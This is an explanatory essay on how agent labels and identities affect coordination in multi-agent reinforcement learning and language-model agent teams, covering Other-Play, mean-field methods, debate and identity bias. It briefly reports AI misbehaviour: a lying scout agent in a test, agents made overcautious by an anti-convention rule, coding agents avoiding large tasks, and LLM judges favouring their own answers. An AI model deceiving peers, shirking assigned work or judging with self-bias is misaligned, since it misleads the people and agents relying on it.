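*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which a team can lose much of its reward if its agents aren't told apart. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team earns 1 point if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate networks can learn their parts and earn the point every time.

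If the agents share a network and have no labels, each chooses 0 with the same probability θ. The team's expected reward is

2 × θⁿᐟ² × (1 − θ)ⁿᐟ².

The team's average score is highest when θ is 1/2, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Four agents then produce each of the 16 possible combinations equally often. Only 0011 and 1100 earn the point, so the team averages 2/16, or 1/8. A team of ten averages about 0.002.

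The loss is this large partly because only two particular splits earn the point. If any equal split of four agents earned it, six of the 16 combinations would succeed and the average score would be 3/8. With ten agents, the average would be about 0.25 instead of 0.002. The game also allows only one attempt. In a longer task, agents could split at random and then keep to their parts if each remembered its own choice.

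The usual fix is to give the network each agent's index as an extra input. The network can then learn to have agents 1 and 2 choose 0 and agents 3 and 4 choose 1. As at the doorway, each agent needs only its own label for this.

### When an index helps and when it hurts

An index gives the network enough information to tell agents apart, but learning to use it can be difficult. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to training robots to run a restaurant. Cooks can share what they learn about chopping, but their work has almost nothing in common with that of waiters.

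One test used a simple game in which each agent has to reach the landmark of its own colour but can't see any agent's colour. Without an index to identify them, agents that share a network can't work out where to go and tend to settle somewhere between the landmarks. With an index, they have all the information they need, but they still did much worse with as few as three colours. A larger network didn't solve the problem. One explanation is interference, in which training the network on one agent's task damages what it has learned for another's.

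Christianos and colleagues solve this by sharing networks only within groups. Before the main training, the agents act at random while a separate model learns to predict each agent's observations and rewards. The method groups agents for which these predictions are similar and gives each group its own network. The researchers used it with up to 200 agents, in four groups of 50. For this task, labeling agents by type was more useful than labeling each individual.

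Later methods keep individual labels but try to reduce the interference. *HyperMARL* (2024) traces much of it to the common practice of feeding the index into the network with the agent's observations. It instead feeds the index into a separate network, which generates the parameters of each agent's decision network. This made the training updates less erratic and let agents specialise. In *Prism* (2026), Kim, Oh and Kim have all agents share most of a network's structure, while each agent learns how strongly to use the network's different components.

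Labels can also make training less stable. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a shared network to reach a single goal on a grid. With index labels, the agents coordinated reliably on small, uncrowded grids, but learning became unstable and coordination collapsed as the grids grew larger or more crowded. Removing the indices eliminated both the instability and the reliable coordination. An index is therefore most worth the added instability when the task requires agents to act differently.

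The labels can be coarse. In *MAWAM* (2026), several robots handle objects together, and each has a label for its role. When every robot had the same role label, success fell from 100% to 8% in a task that involved aiming a camera, and from 78% to 0% in one that involved placing food. In the camera task, two robots hold the camera and a third presents a piece of meat. Success stayed at 100% when only the two camera holders shared a role label. They had their own views and controls, so they didn't need separate labels.

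### Conventions that fail with new partners

Agents that train together can come to rely on arbitrary labels that mean nothing to other agents. Suppose one company's robots learn that the lower number goes first, and another company's robots learn the opposite. Each fleet works well on its own, but when robots 3 and 8 from different fleets meet, they either collide or both wait.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a game of ten levers. Two players choose a lever without communicating and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents usually train by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners, so they settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1. But separately trained agents have no reason to settle on the same one. They match about one time in nine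 and average 0.11, whereas they would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever.

Other-Play is a training method that removes such conventions. Self-play looks for strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise the expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. One agent's lever 3 may be its partner's lever 7, so "always choose lever 3" no longer works. The 0.9 lever remains recognisable by its payoff under every relabelling, and the agents learn to choose it. (A later section covers networks whose structure makes them ignore the order of their peers.)

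The researchers also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colours and numbers. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

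Other-Play treated the five colours as interchangeable during training and raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predict whether a card is playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club also averaged more points with an Other-Play agent (15.75) than with a self-play agent (9.15).

These agents work best with partners that also avoid arbitrary conventions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that the agents fail with partners that use such conventions. Other-Play can also leave several equally good strategies, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a common rule for choosing among them. In its example, robots that must avoid a collision can swerve left or right, which requires a convention, or slow down, which is safe without one. If every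 option is equally arbitrary, removing conventions doesn't tell the agents what to do. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore has agents coordinate around what they are both attending to at the time.

### Learning what kind of partner it is

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins partners it hasn't trained with and learns how they behave while working with them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues give the example of a robot joining an existing football team. One approach is to infer each partner's type from its actions.

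Suppose a delivery robot joins a warehouse where half the other robots are careful and half are pushy. At doorways, careful robots wait 90% of the time and pushy ones 20%. If the newcomer meets a robot that waits at the first doorway, the probability that this robot is careful rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the same robot waits again, the probability rises to 95%, and the newcomer can plan to go first.

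For this to work, the newcomer must know which robot made each move. If it mixes together the moves of one careful and one pushy robot, it sees a robot wait about 55% of the time and can't tell which one to give way to. Labels that last for the shift are enough, though recognizing the robots the next day would save it from repeating the inference.

A name alone can't replace this inference at a first meeting. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) includes a comparison in which agents get an "opponent ID" at the start instead of inferring what their partner is like. For the simplest partners, this ID gives the probability that the partner takes each action in each situation. That is a full description of the partner's behaviour, which a stranger's serial number would not provide.

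### Language-model agents

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that language models are often bad at reasoning about unfamiliar partners, although in principle they could do it without special training. In one of the paper's games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

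If Alice and Bob agree on what the light means, they score 10. If Bob has to guess, they average 0, so strangers do best by removing the wall for a guaranteed 5. Instead, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice consistently used "on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 as Bob decided that "on" naturally meant the dog. Gemini's convention worked when it played with itself but failed with a partner that had chosen the opposite.

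Alphabetical order is another tempting convention that depends on irrelevant details. In English "cat" comes before "dog", but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so agents that read the rules in different languages can reach opposite conclusions.

Telling a model its partner's type made matters worse. Without this information, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. A type label helps only if agents of that type share a convention. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and the small Qwen3-14B found the best strategy.

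The researchers then gave agents a written rule to avoid arbitrary conventions, including any assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. With this rule, the models consistently removed the wall. The rule reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where agents could have developed a convention as they played, it made them too cautious to do so.

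Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested a similar rule on agents that had to divide up work. Two copies of one model had to collect eight targets in at most ten steps, without communicating. Some targets counted only if exactly one agent chose them, and others only if both did. If two agents choose among eight targets with the same probabilities, they pick the same target at least one time in eight. When every target needs exactly one agent, their chance of finishing in the minimum of four steps is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

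In an initial test without randomness, the two agents never completed the dividing task, even when they were named "Leader" and "Follower", because nothing tied either name to particular targets. Yuan and colleagues' Theory of Scene prompt makes that link by having each agent work out whether the targets need one agent or both, put them in an order, and take the share that belongs to its role. The table compares success rates for four of the prompts they tested, all of which used the same role names.

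| Instructions to the agents | One agent per target | Both agents per target | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason and act, with no coordination method | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the other agent's choice | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Predicting the other agent helped less than one might expect. When the agents had to separate, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time, because each was trying to predict a copy that was doing the same. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in groups of ten, where the agents often noticed that the group was oscillating but couldn't settle which of them should change course.

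The rule against arbitrary conventions did badly because the agents rejected both "Leader takes the first target" and "Follower takes the first target" as equally arbitrary. Hayler and colleagues designed the rule for separately developed agents, for which such caution makes sense. Copies of one model are more likely to divide the work the same way when given the same roles. Agents from different developers may order the targets differently, so they need an agreed rule as well as labels.

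In all these tasks, the labels only need to last until the task is done. The robots at the doorway could each draw a random number between one and a million, compare numbers and let the robot with the lower one go first. If the numbers matched, which would happen about once in a million meetings, they would draw again. They could discard the numbers once both were through.

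## How do the value and cost of tracking change as the group grows?

The robots at the doorway can draw new numbers at every meeting, which takes no more effort in a fleet of ten thousand than in a fleet of ten. Remembering individual peers doesn't scale as well, because a larger group has more peers to remember, and an agent that meets them at random meets each one less often.

### How the value of personal memory falls

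Suppose the system pairs N agents at random in every round, with the same payoffs as before, and a cheated agent retaliates only against the peer that cheated it. As with two agents, cheating gains 1 point once, but the cheat now loses a point only when it meets its victim again. The chance of that in each of the expected δ/(1 − δ) later rounds is 1/(N − 1), so fair dealing pays at least as well if

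δ/(1 − δ) × 1/(N − 1) ≥ 1,

which simplifies to δ ≥ (N − 1)/N.

For two agents, the threshold is 1/2. It rises to 0.9 for ten agents and 0.99 for a hundred. Equivalently, the expected number of rounds, including the current one, must be at least N. A hundred agents that each exist for a single short task are unlikely to meet this condition.

In a larger group, an agent can also use its memory to avoid bad partners less often, because more of its partners are new to it. After 20 rounds, the chance that an agent has already dealt with its next partner is about 91% in a group of ten, 18% in a group of 100, and 2% in a group of 1,000.

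Random pairing, rather than size alone, causes this decline. A purchaser that chooses its own suppliers can stay with the first honest one it finds. If half of the suppliers are honest, it loses about 1.7 points on the search with ten suppliers and just under 2 with a hundred. After that, it has to remember only one name. A shared record also remains effective in large groups. If every partner consults it, the threshold in the condition from the section on reputation stays at 1/2 for any N.

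### Storing and reading the records

If every agent keeps its own record of every peer, a group of N agents needs N(N − 1) records. That is 90 for ten agents, 9,900 for a hundred and 999,000 for a thousand. A shared board needs only one record per agent, so a thousand agents need a thousand records. But the board reduces reading only if each agent looks up just the peer it is about to deal with. If all thousand agents read the whole board before each decision, they read a million entries between them.

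Language-model agents keep these records as text, and the model has to process whatever part the surrounding software retrieves. Suppose a note about one peer takes 100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. An agent that rereads its notes on 999 peers before each decision reads about 100,000 tokens, but only 100 if the software retrieves just the note on its current partner.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The team produced about 2 billion tokens of output, or roughly 2 million per agent. If each agent had written one 100-token note about every peer, output would have grown by about 5%. Rereading all the notes before each decision would soon have used far more tokens, since 20 decisions would have required each agent to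 read another 2 million.

Names can also reduce the amount of reading, because they let an agent message one peer instead of everyone. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol played Minecraft for three hours with the goal of building a thriving civilisation. They had a directory of agents and sent one another about 5,900 direct messages, or 118 each. If each message had one recipient, the agents had about 5,900 messages to read in total. Sending every message to the whole group would have raised this to about 289,000.

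### What an agent saves by ignoring names

Suppose a controller manages 100 robots, each of which is idle, busy or broken. If it matters which robot is in which state, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If only the number of robots in each state matters, there are 5,151. With no idle robots, the number of busy ones can be anything from 0 to 100, which makes 101 cases. With one idle robot there are 100 cases, and so on, for a total of 101 + 100 + … + 1.

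Mean-field methods use this saving to train large groups. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018), each agent learns from its own situation and the average action of its neighbours, without a separate input for each neighbour. In one example, nine agents on a grid each choose up or down. An agent gets −2 points if none of its four neighbours matches its choice, and one more point for each neighbour that does. The neighbours' choices can form 16 patterns, but the agent has to distinguish only five cases, from no neighbours choosing up to all four.

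The average loses nothing in this example because every matching neighbour adds the same amount. In general, it is an approximation. The neighbours' differences from the average add up to zero, and the effects of these differences also cancel if each neighbour's influence is roughly proportional to its action. Otherwise, some error remains.

Such methods assume that the agents are interchangeable, that no single agent has much influence on the others, and that the group is large (Carmona and Laurière, 2026, *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*). Under suitable conditions, the approximation error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. Suppose each robot is busy half the time, independently of the others. The share of busy robots typically differs from 50% by about 5 percentage points in a fleet of 100 and by 0.5 points in a fleet of 10,000. So as the group grows,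 the approximation becomes more accurate, while tracking individuals takes more resources. The approximation also makes simulation faster, because updating all the agents from a few averages takes a number of steps proportional to N, while evaluating every pair takes a number proportional to N².

The independence in this example may not hold for copies of one language model. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game together, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If all the robots in a fleet react to the same news in the same way, the share that is busy can jump from 0 to 100%, and adding more robots won't make that share steadier. Mean-field models can include such shared shocks, but the designer has to anticipate them.

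Even counting how many robots are in each state can become unmanageable. With ten possible states instead of three, 100 robots have about 4.3 trillion combinations of counts. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies a coordinator that sees a random sample of k agents at each step. With ten states and a sample of ten robots, the coordinator has to distinguish just 92,378 combinations.

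Their method alternates between training the coordinator and training the other agents, which all follow one policy. They proved that it reaches a pair of policies that neither side, changing alone, could improve by more than order 1/√k, where k is the sample size. This error doesn't depend on the size of the group, and the coordinator doesn't need to recognise an agent it has sampled before. However, a better pair may exist that the two sides could reach only by changing together.

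### Networks that ignore the order of peers

An ordinary neural network can respond differently when the same peers appear in a different order. Ten peers can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and the network has to learn from examples that the order is irrelevant. Permutation-invariant networks have this property built in. A standard form is

output = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)),

where xⱼ describes peer j. The function φ processes every peer in the same way, and the order of the terms doesn't change their sum. The function ρ then converts the sum into an output. In practice, both functions are small neural networks.

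*Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that combines each agent's own observation with an average over all agents. In the paper's warehouse example, robot A can fetch either of two shelves, and the better choice depends on where robot B is. Robot A needs to know that another robot is near one of the shelves, but not which robot it is. The controller's network stays compact as the number of agents grows.

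The controller substantially outperformed standard methods on several sets of cooperative tasks. Part of the improvement may come from extra information, because the controller used every agent's observations, while each agent under the standard methods acted only on its own. The controller also gives two agents with identical observations the same instruction, or the same odds of each instruction, so the doorway problem recurs unless something else distinguishes them.

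A plain average gives every peer the same weight. Attention, a mechanism that language models use to relate the parts of a text, lets an agent give more weight to the peers that matter most. Its usual form compares every item with every other, which takes 10,000 comparisons for 100 items. *SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) reduces this to 100 by comparing only the agent itself with the items it observes. The method learned better than earlier ones in a StarCraft combat benchmark and a football simulation.

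SPECTra still labels agents by type, in effect, because it processes allies and enemies separately. An agent that attacks also has to single out one enemy, so it must tell its enemies apart at that moment, but it doesn't have to recognise them in the next match.

### Where averages mislead

An average can be useless when agents differ greatly. In the first example, the suppliers' average reliability was 50%, but no individual supplier was 50% reliable. A purchaser that could recognise individual suppliers earned nearly twice as much as one that knew only the average.

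A few influential peers cause a different problem. Suppose 99 small suppliers each hold one unit of stock and one large supplier holds 99. If the large supplier stops delivering, half the stock is unavailable, although 99% of the suppliers are still working. Carmona and Laurière mention models that treat a major agent separately or divide the population into groups, but describe such models as rare.

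In a sparse network, an agent deals with only a few neighbours. A robot in a fleet of 1,000 can learn little about the three it works beside from the fleet's average, and the average of those three doesn't become more stable as the fleet grows. If each robot tracks only its three neighbours, the whole fleet needs 3,000 records, compared with 999,000 if every robot tracks all the others.

A hostile minority can bias an average in groups of any size. Suppose traffic on a road moves at 50 km/h, but a quarter of the scouts falsely report 10 km/h. The average report is 40 km/h, whether there are four scouts or 4,000. The median would be 50 km/h, without any need to identify who sent each report, as long as honest scouts are the majority and nobody can report more than once.

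Anthropic tested whether language models learn to discount a liar. In each run, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. At higher lying rates, route accuracy stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. An agent can use these contradictions to exclude the liar only if it can link each report to the same scout's earlier ones.

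### Tracking only some peers

A designer can combine individual tracking with averages. One option is to have each agent remember only its frequent partners. If a particular peer accounts for a share p of an agent's rounds, the calculation at the start of this section gives a threshold of

δ ≥ 1/(1 + p).

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has ten regular partners, each accounting for 5% of its rounds. The threshold for fair dealing between regular partners is then about 0.95, compared with 0.999 under random pairing. The agents need 10,000 records in total, about 1% of the number needed for full tracking. The other half of each agent's deals are with near-strangers, where personal retaliation hardly deters cheating, so the agent could look up a shared record or ask for a deposit.

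Another option is to track types or roles. Suppose the controller's 100 robots consist of 50 carriers and 50 packers, and it counts how many of each are idle, busy or broken. Each type has 1,326 possible combinations of counts, so the two types together have about 1.76 million. That is 341 times as many as without types, but still a tiny fraction of 3¹⁰⁰.

The biologist Mark Moffett draws a similar contrast between animal societies in *Human Identity and the Evolution of Societies* (2013). In some, such as chimpanzee communities, members know one another individually. In anonymous societies, members identify one another by shared labels. Ants in a colony share a scent, so an ant can tell a nestmate from an intruder without having met either before. According to Moffett, humans are the only vertebrates whose societies grow well beyond about 200 members, which they manage by using society-wide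 labels while still knowing some members personally. An ant's scent works like a type label, since it shows which colony the ant belongs to but not how that ant has behaved. Not knowing a peer's past behavior is less risky in an ant colony than in a market, because nestmates usually share an interest in the colony's success and traders often don't.

### How large agent teams address their peers

The thousand agents in Martin's 2026 account consisted of one lead and 999 helpers. The lead divided up the work, and the helpers were to ask it if a task was unclear. All the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The description of their tools and instructions mentions no personal names, directory or direct messages. The agents may have had identifiers in the database, but the design as described relies on two roles and a record of the tasks.

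This suited the work because software checked every proof, so an agent could safely build on one without knowing who had written it. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state. The researchers solved this with a shared graph, organised by statement rather than by agent, that showed which statements still needed proof.

The agents in that earlier project had names, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* replaces these "working names" with bracketed descriptions when it quotes their reasoning. In one passage, an agent accepts a peer's correction after reworking the mathematics. In another, an agent rejects a peer's estimate that a lemma would take days, because the proof needed a result that the project had estimated would take months. In both cases, the agent judged the argument on its merits rather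 than on the peer's record.

Names mattered more in Y Combinator's Minecraft experiment. An agent called Ines kept a list of which agents were hungry or injured, so that food would reach the right ones. A count wouldn't have been enough. Names also influenced who led the group. Ada came first in the directory and became the de facto leader, and other agents asked her to approve their plans. To keep list order from determining who leads, a designer could show each agent the directory in a different order, though the group might then take longer to settle on a leader.

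Assigning roles doesn't reliably solve the problems of size. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes, and the drop was steepest for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared work and still merged a large share of their changes. Telling the agents which kinds of teams to form, or naming one of them CEO, made little difference.

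Cursor's *self driving codebases* describes coding agents without assigned roles that avoided large tasks and made small, safe changes instead. The developers responded by dividing the work among a planner, an executor, workers and a judge. These roles make an agent responsible for the large tasks, but two workers can still edit the same file at once. To prevent that, a worker needs to know whether a peer is editing the file. A temporary entry in a shared database is enough, and the peer can delete it after the edit.

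## Do labels showing who said what distort agents' judgement?

When several agents answer the same question, labels showing who gave each answer may change how much weight an agent gives to each one. Researchers have studied this mainly in multi-agent debate. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the answers and reasoning of one or more peers, together with its own earlier answer, and answers again. After one or more such rounds, the group adopts the majority answer. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 81.5% of published approaches use copies of a single model and 27.8% mix different models, with some doing both.

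If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they copy one another, they are right or wrong together, so the vote is no more accurate than a single agent. In a debate, agents can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also copy them.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in groups of three copies of the same small model. Debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over a simple vote for two of the three models tested, with no clear gain for the third. It also made unanimous wrong answers more common, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents that had debated for twelve rounds corrected errors about as well as 1.02 to 1.07 independent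 voters would.

Mixed groups may gain more from deliberation. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that it improved on simple aggregation in tasks such as estimation and forecasting, provided the models came from different families.

### Separating belief from bias

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026) studied what happens when an agent can tell its own answer from a peer's. In one example, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B correctly attributed a baby's diarrhoea to trouble digesting milk sugar. Its peer also blamed the milk but chose the option for fruit sugar. When labels showed which answer was its own, the agent repeated its correct reasoning but switched to the peer's wrong option. Without labels, it compared the two arguments and chose the correct option.

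They use two measures, both of which count only cases where an agent and its peer disagreed in the previous round. Conformity is how often the agent then gives the peer's previous answer, and obstinacy is how often it repeats its own. The two may add up to less than 100%, because the agent can also switch to a third answer.

High conformity doesn't prove that a label has distorted the agent's judgement, since the agent may have doubted its own answer anyway. Choi and colleagues therefore model an agent as holding some units of belief in each possible answer and choosing each answer with a probability proportional to its units. Reading the previous answers adds w(self) units to the agent's own answer and w(peer) units to the peer's. If b(self) and b(peer) are the units it held before, and T is the total afterwards, then

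conformity − obstinacy = [b(peer) − b(self)]/T + [w(peer) − w(self)]/T.

The fraction with the b's reflects what the agent already believed, and the one with the w's reflects whose answer it was.

Suppose an agent holds three units of belief in its own answer and three in its peer's. It then adds one unit for its own answer and three for the peer's, for a total of ten. It now adopts the peer's answer with probability 6/10 and keeps its own with probability 4/10. The gap of 0.2 comes entirely from the unequal weights, since adding two units for each answer would have given each a probability of 1/2.

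A biased agent can still favour its own answer. If it starts with five units for its own answer and one for the peer's, the same unequal weights lead it to switch 40% of the time, compared with 30% under equal weights.

The researchers estimate this bias by subtracting the gap without labels from the gap with labels, and call the result the identity bias coefficient. A positive value means that the labels push the agent towards its peer, and a negative one towards itself.

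### What happened when the labels disappeared

The experiment used five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In each debate, five copies of one model answered a question, and each copy read one peer's answer. The questions came from four benchmarks covering graduate-level science, medicine, sentence completion and school mathematics. For the anonymous version, the researchers labelled each copy's own answer and its peer's "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", in random order.

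Labels pushed agents towards the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were Mistral 7B on medicine and on mathematics. The table shows what agents did after a disagreement on the medical questions.

| Model | Adopted peer's answer, with labels | Kept own answer, with labels | Adopted peer's answer, no labels | Kept own answer, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
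| Mistral 7B | 40% | 49% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 27% | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 19% | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62% | 38% | 51% | 47% |

Removing the labels reduced the gap between conformity and obstinacy from 0.608 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model. Without labels, the gap should average zero, because both answers come from copies of the same model and nothing in the prompt shows which is the agent's own. The measured gaps without labels ranged from −0.157 to 0.111 across all the benchmarks. Chance may explain why they weren't zero, since counting only disagreements leaves fewer cases.

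On the medical questions, removing the labels also reduced Qwen2.5 32B's switches from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but reduced switches from a wrong answer to a peer's right one by only 14.9%. These are relative changes, so they don't show how many more agents ended up right. Suppose 100 right agents each face a wrong peer, and 100 wrong agents each face a right one. If 20 of the right agents and 86 of the wrong ones would have switched with labels, removing the labels prevents about 13 switches in each group, and the total number of right answers stays the same. If 70 and 87 would have switched, 32 more agents end up right. Qwen2.5 32B adopted its peer's answer after 80% of disagreements, which is closer to the second case.

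Even so, the debates' final accuracy stayed largely the same for the three models the researchers checked. One likely reason is that a vote among five agents already overrules many individual mistakes. Choi and colleagues also argue that their model predicts no general improvement. If every agent in a group holds six units of belief in the right answer and four in the wrong one, the answers an agent reads are right 60% of the time. They therefore add belief in the same 6:4 ratio on average, whatever weight each source gets. But this reasoning excludes the possibility that good arguments persuade more agents than bad ones, which is the main reason to have agents debate.

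The experiment may also overstate the effect of the labels themselves. The labelled prompt presents the agent's own answer, then the peer's under the heading of "other agents' opinions", and asks the agent to consider "these agents' opinions" in an updated response. The anonymous prompt asks it to consider both answers. An agent that follows instructions closely might favour its peer's answer simply because the labelled prompt asks it to consider only that one.

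### More rounds, more peers and experts

The bias increased in a second round of debate for all five models. For a Qwen2.5 7B agent, the labels had less effect on every benchmark with four disagreeing peers than with one, although the paper's main text warns that the bias can compound as peers are added. But removing the labels doesn't stop an agent from following a majority. If every answer adds two units and four peers agree on an answer different from the agent's, their answer gets eight units and the agent's gets two.

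The researchers also tested "heterogeneous agents", which were copies of one model instructed to act as a doctor, psychologist, mathematician, programmer or general assistant. On the medical questions, their identity bias coefficient was somewhat smaller than that of identical agents, for instance 0.390 instead of 0.584 for Qwen2.5 32B. This test doesn't show what would happen with agents that run on different models.

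Labels could be useful if they revealed who was an expert. To test this, Choi and colleagues compared how often agents adopted the answers of the "doctor" and the "assistant". Removing the labels reduced the adoption rate from 52% to 35% for the doctor and from 64% to 43% for the assistant, a drop of about a third in both cases. But both were roughly 80% accurate, so neither was a real expert compared with the other. The samples may also have been tiny, because the exact percentages would fit just 23 disagreements with the doctor and 14 with the assistant.

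The labels in the main experiment also distinguished only "self" from "peer". They didn't show which peer had given an answer or how often that peer had been right. The results therefore support hiding from an agent which answer is its own, but they don't show whether agents should know their peers' track records, which the next section discusses.

### The same label can work in the opposite direction

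Batra and colleagues tested the label more directly. They swapped which text was marked as the agent's own answer and which as a peer's, without changing the wording. All three of their models gave a text more weight when it was labelled as their own. The measured shifts imply that if an agent were equally likely to choose either of two answers, changing one answer's label from a peer's to the agent's own would raise the chance of choosing it from 50% to 68% for Qwen3.5 9B, 75% for Llama 3.1 8B and 79% for Gemma 4 E4B. Changing the text's position in the prompt had about one fortieth of the effect, so the random order in Choi and colleagues' anonymous prompt probably matters little.

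This seems to contradict the earlier result, and Llama 3.1 8B took part in both experiments. One difference is that Batra and colleagues measured the model's preference before it had written any new reasoning, while Choi and colleagues let it reason first. Llama's preference could change as it reasons. In cases where Llama changed its answer during a debate, Batra and colleagues found that its preference before reasoning matched the new answer only 52% of the time. No experiment has yet established whether this explains the contradiction. The direction of the bias may depend on the set-up, so a designer can't correct for it just by telling agents to trust themselves more.

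Labels also affect models that judge finished work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels attributing a research proposal to the judge or to another model significantly changed the ratings of identical text. The actual author had no significant effect on the ratings.

### Roles and model names

Some systems give agents titles such as "lead" or "expert". *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested such titles on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw short answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. When the peers were split between right and wrong answers, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised the share of right answers that became wrong (from 15.6% to 20.6%) and slightly lowered the share of wrong answers that became right (from 32.7% to 30.4%).

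The researchers then had peers with titles endorse one answer and peers without titles endorse another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to the titled peers' answer about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. Part of this increase comes simply from more peers supporting that answer, but the models clearly didn't separate good advice from bad.

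A peer's title influences some models more than others. When Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, the difference had a substantial effect on Gemma 4 E4B, little effect on Qwen3.5 9B and almost none on Llama 3.1 8B. Describing the peer's track record had a larger effect on all three.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from judging. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to 200 medical questions, with the names of the models that wrote them either visible or hidden. Visible names slightly reduced the judges' preference for their own model's answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the measure of this preference was 2.98 with names hidden and 2.90 with names visible. Only the reduction for Claude Opus 5 was statistically significant. The preference therefore came mostly from something in the answers, such as their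 style or formatting. (A later section discusses whether agents favour their own kind.)

Some systems hide names as a precaution. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) describes councils of four models that rank one another's answers without names. A chair then combines the anonymous answers and the reviews. A designer who hides names has to check every route by which they could reach the agents. In the system studied in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, a fact-checker also normally passes on its own model's name, so removing names from the debaters' messages isn't enough.

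### Can agents recognise an author without a label?

Removing the names doesn't guarantee anonymity, because agents may recognise each other's writing. Earlier models were poor at this. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could tell if they had written a piece of code. Their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. When a model had to pick its own code from a pair, it usually picked the longer or better documented one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was therefore right 84% of the time when the other piece was by DeepSeek-V3, which writes shorter code, but only 32% of the time when it was by GPT-5.

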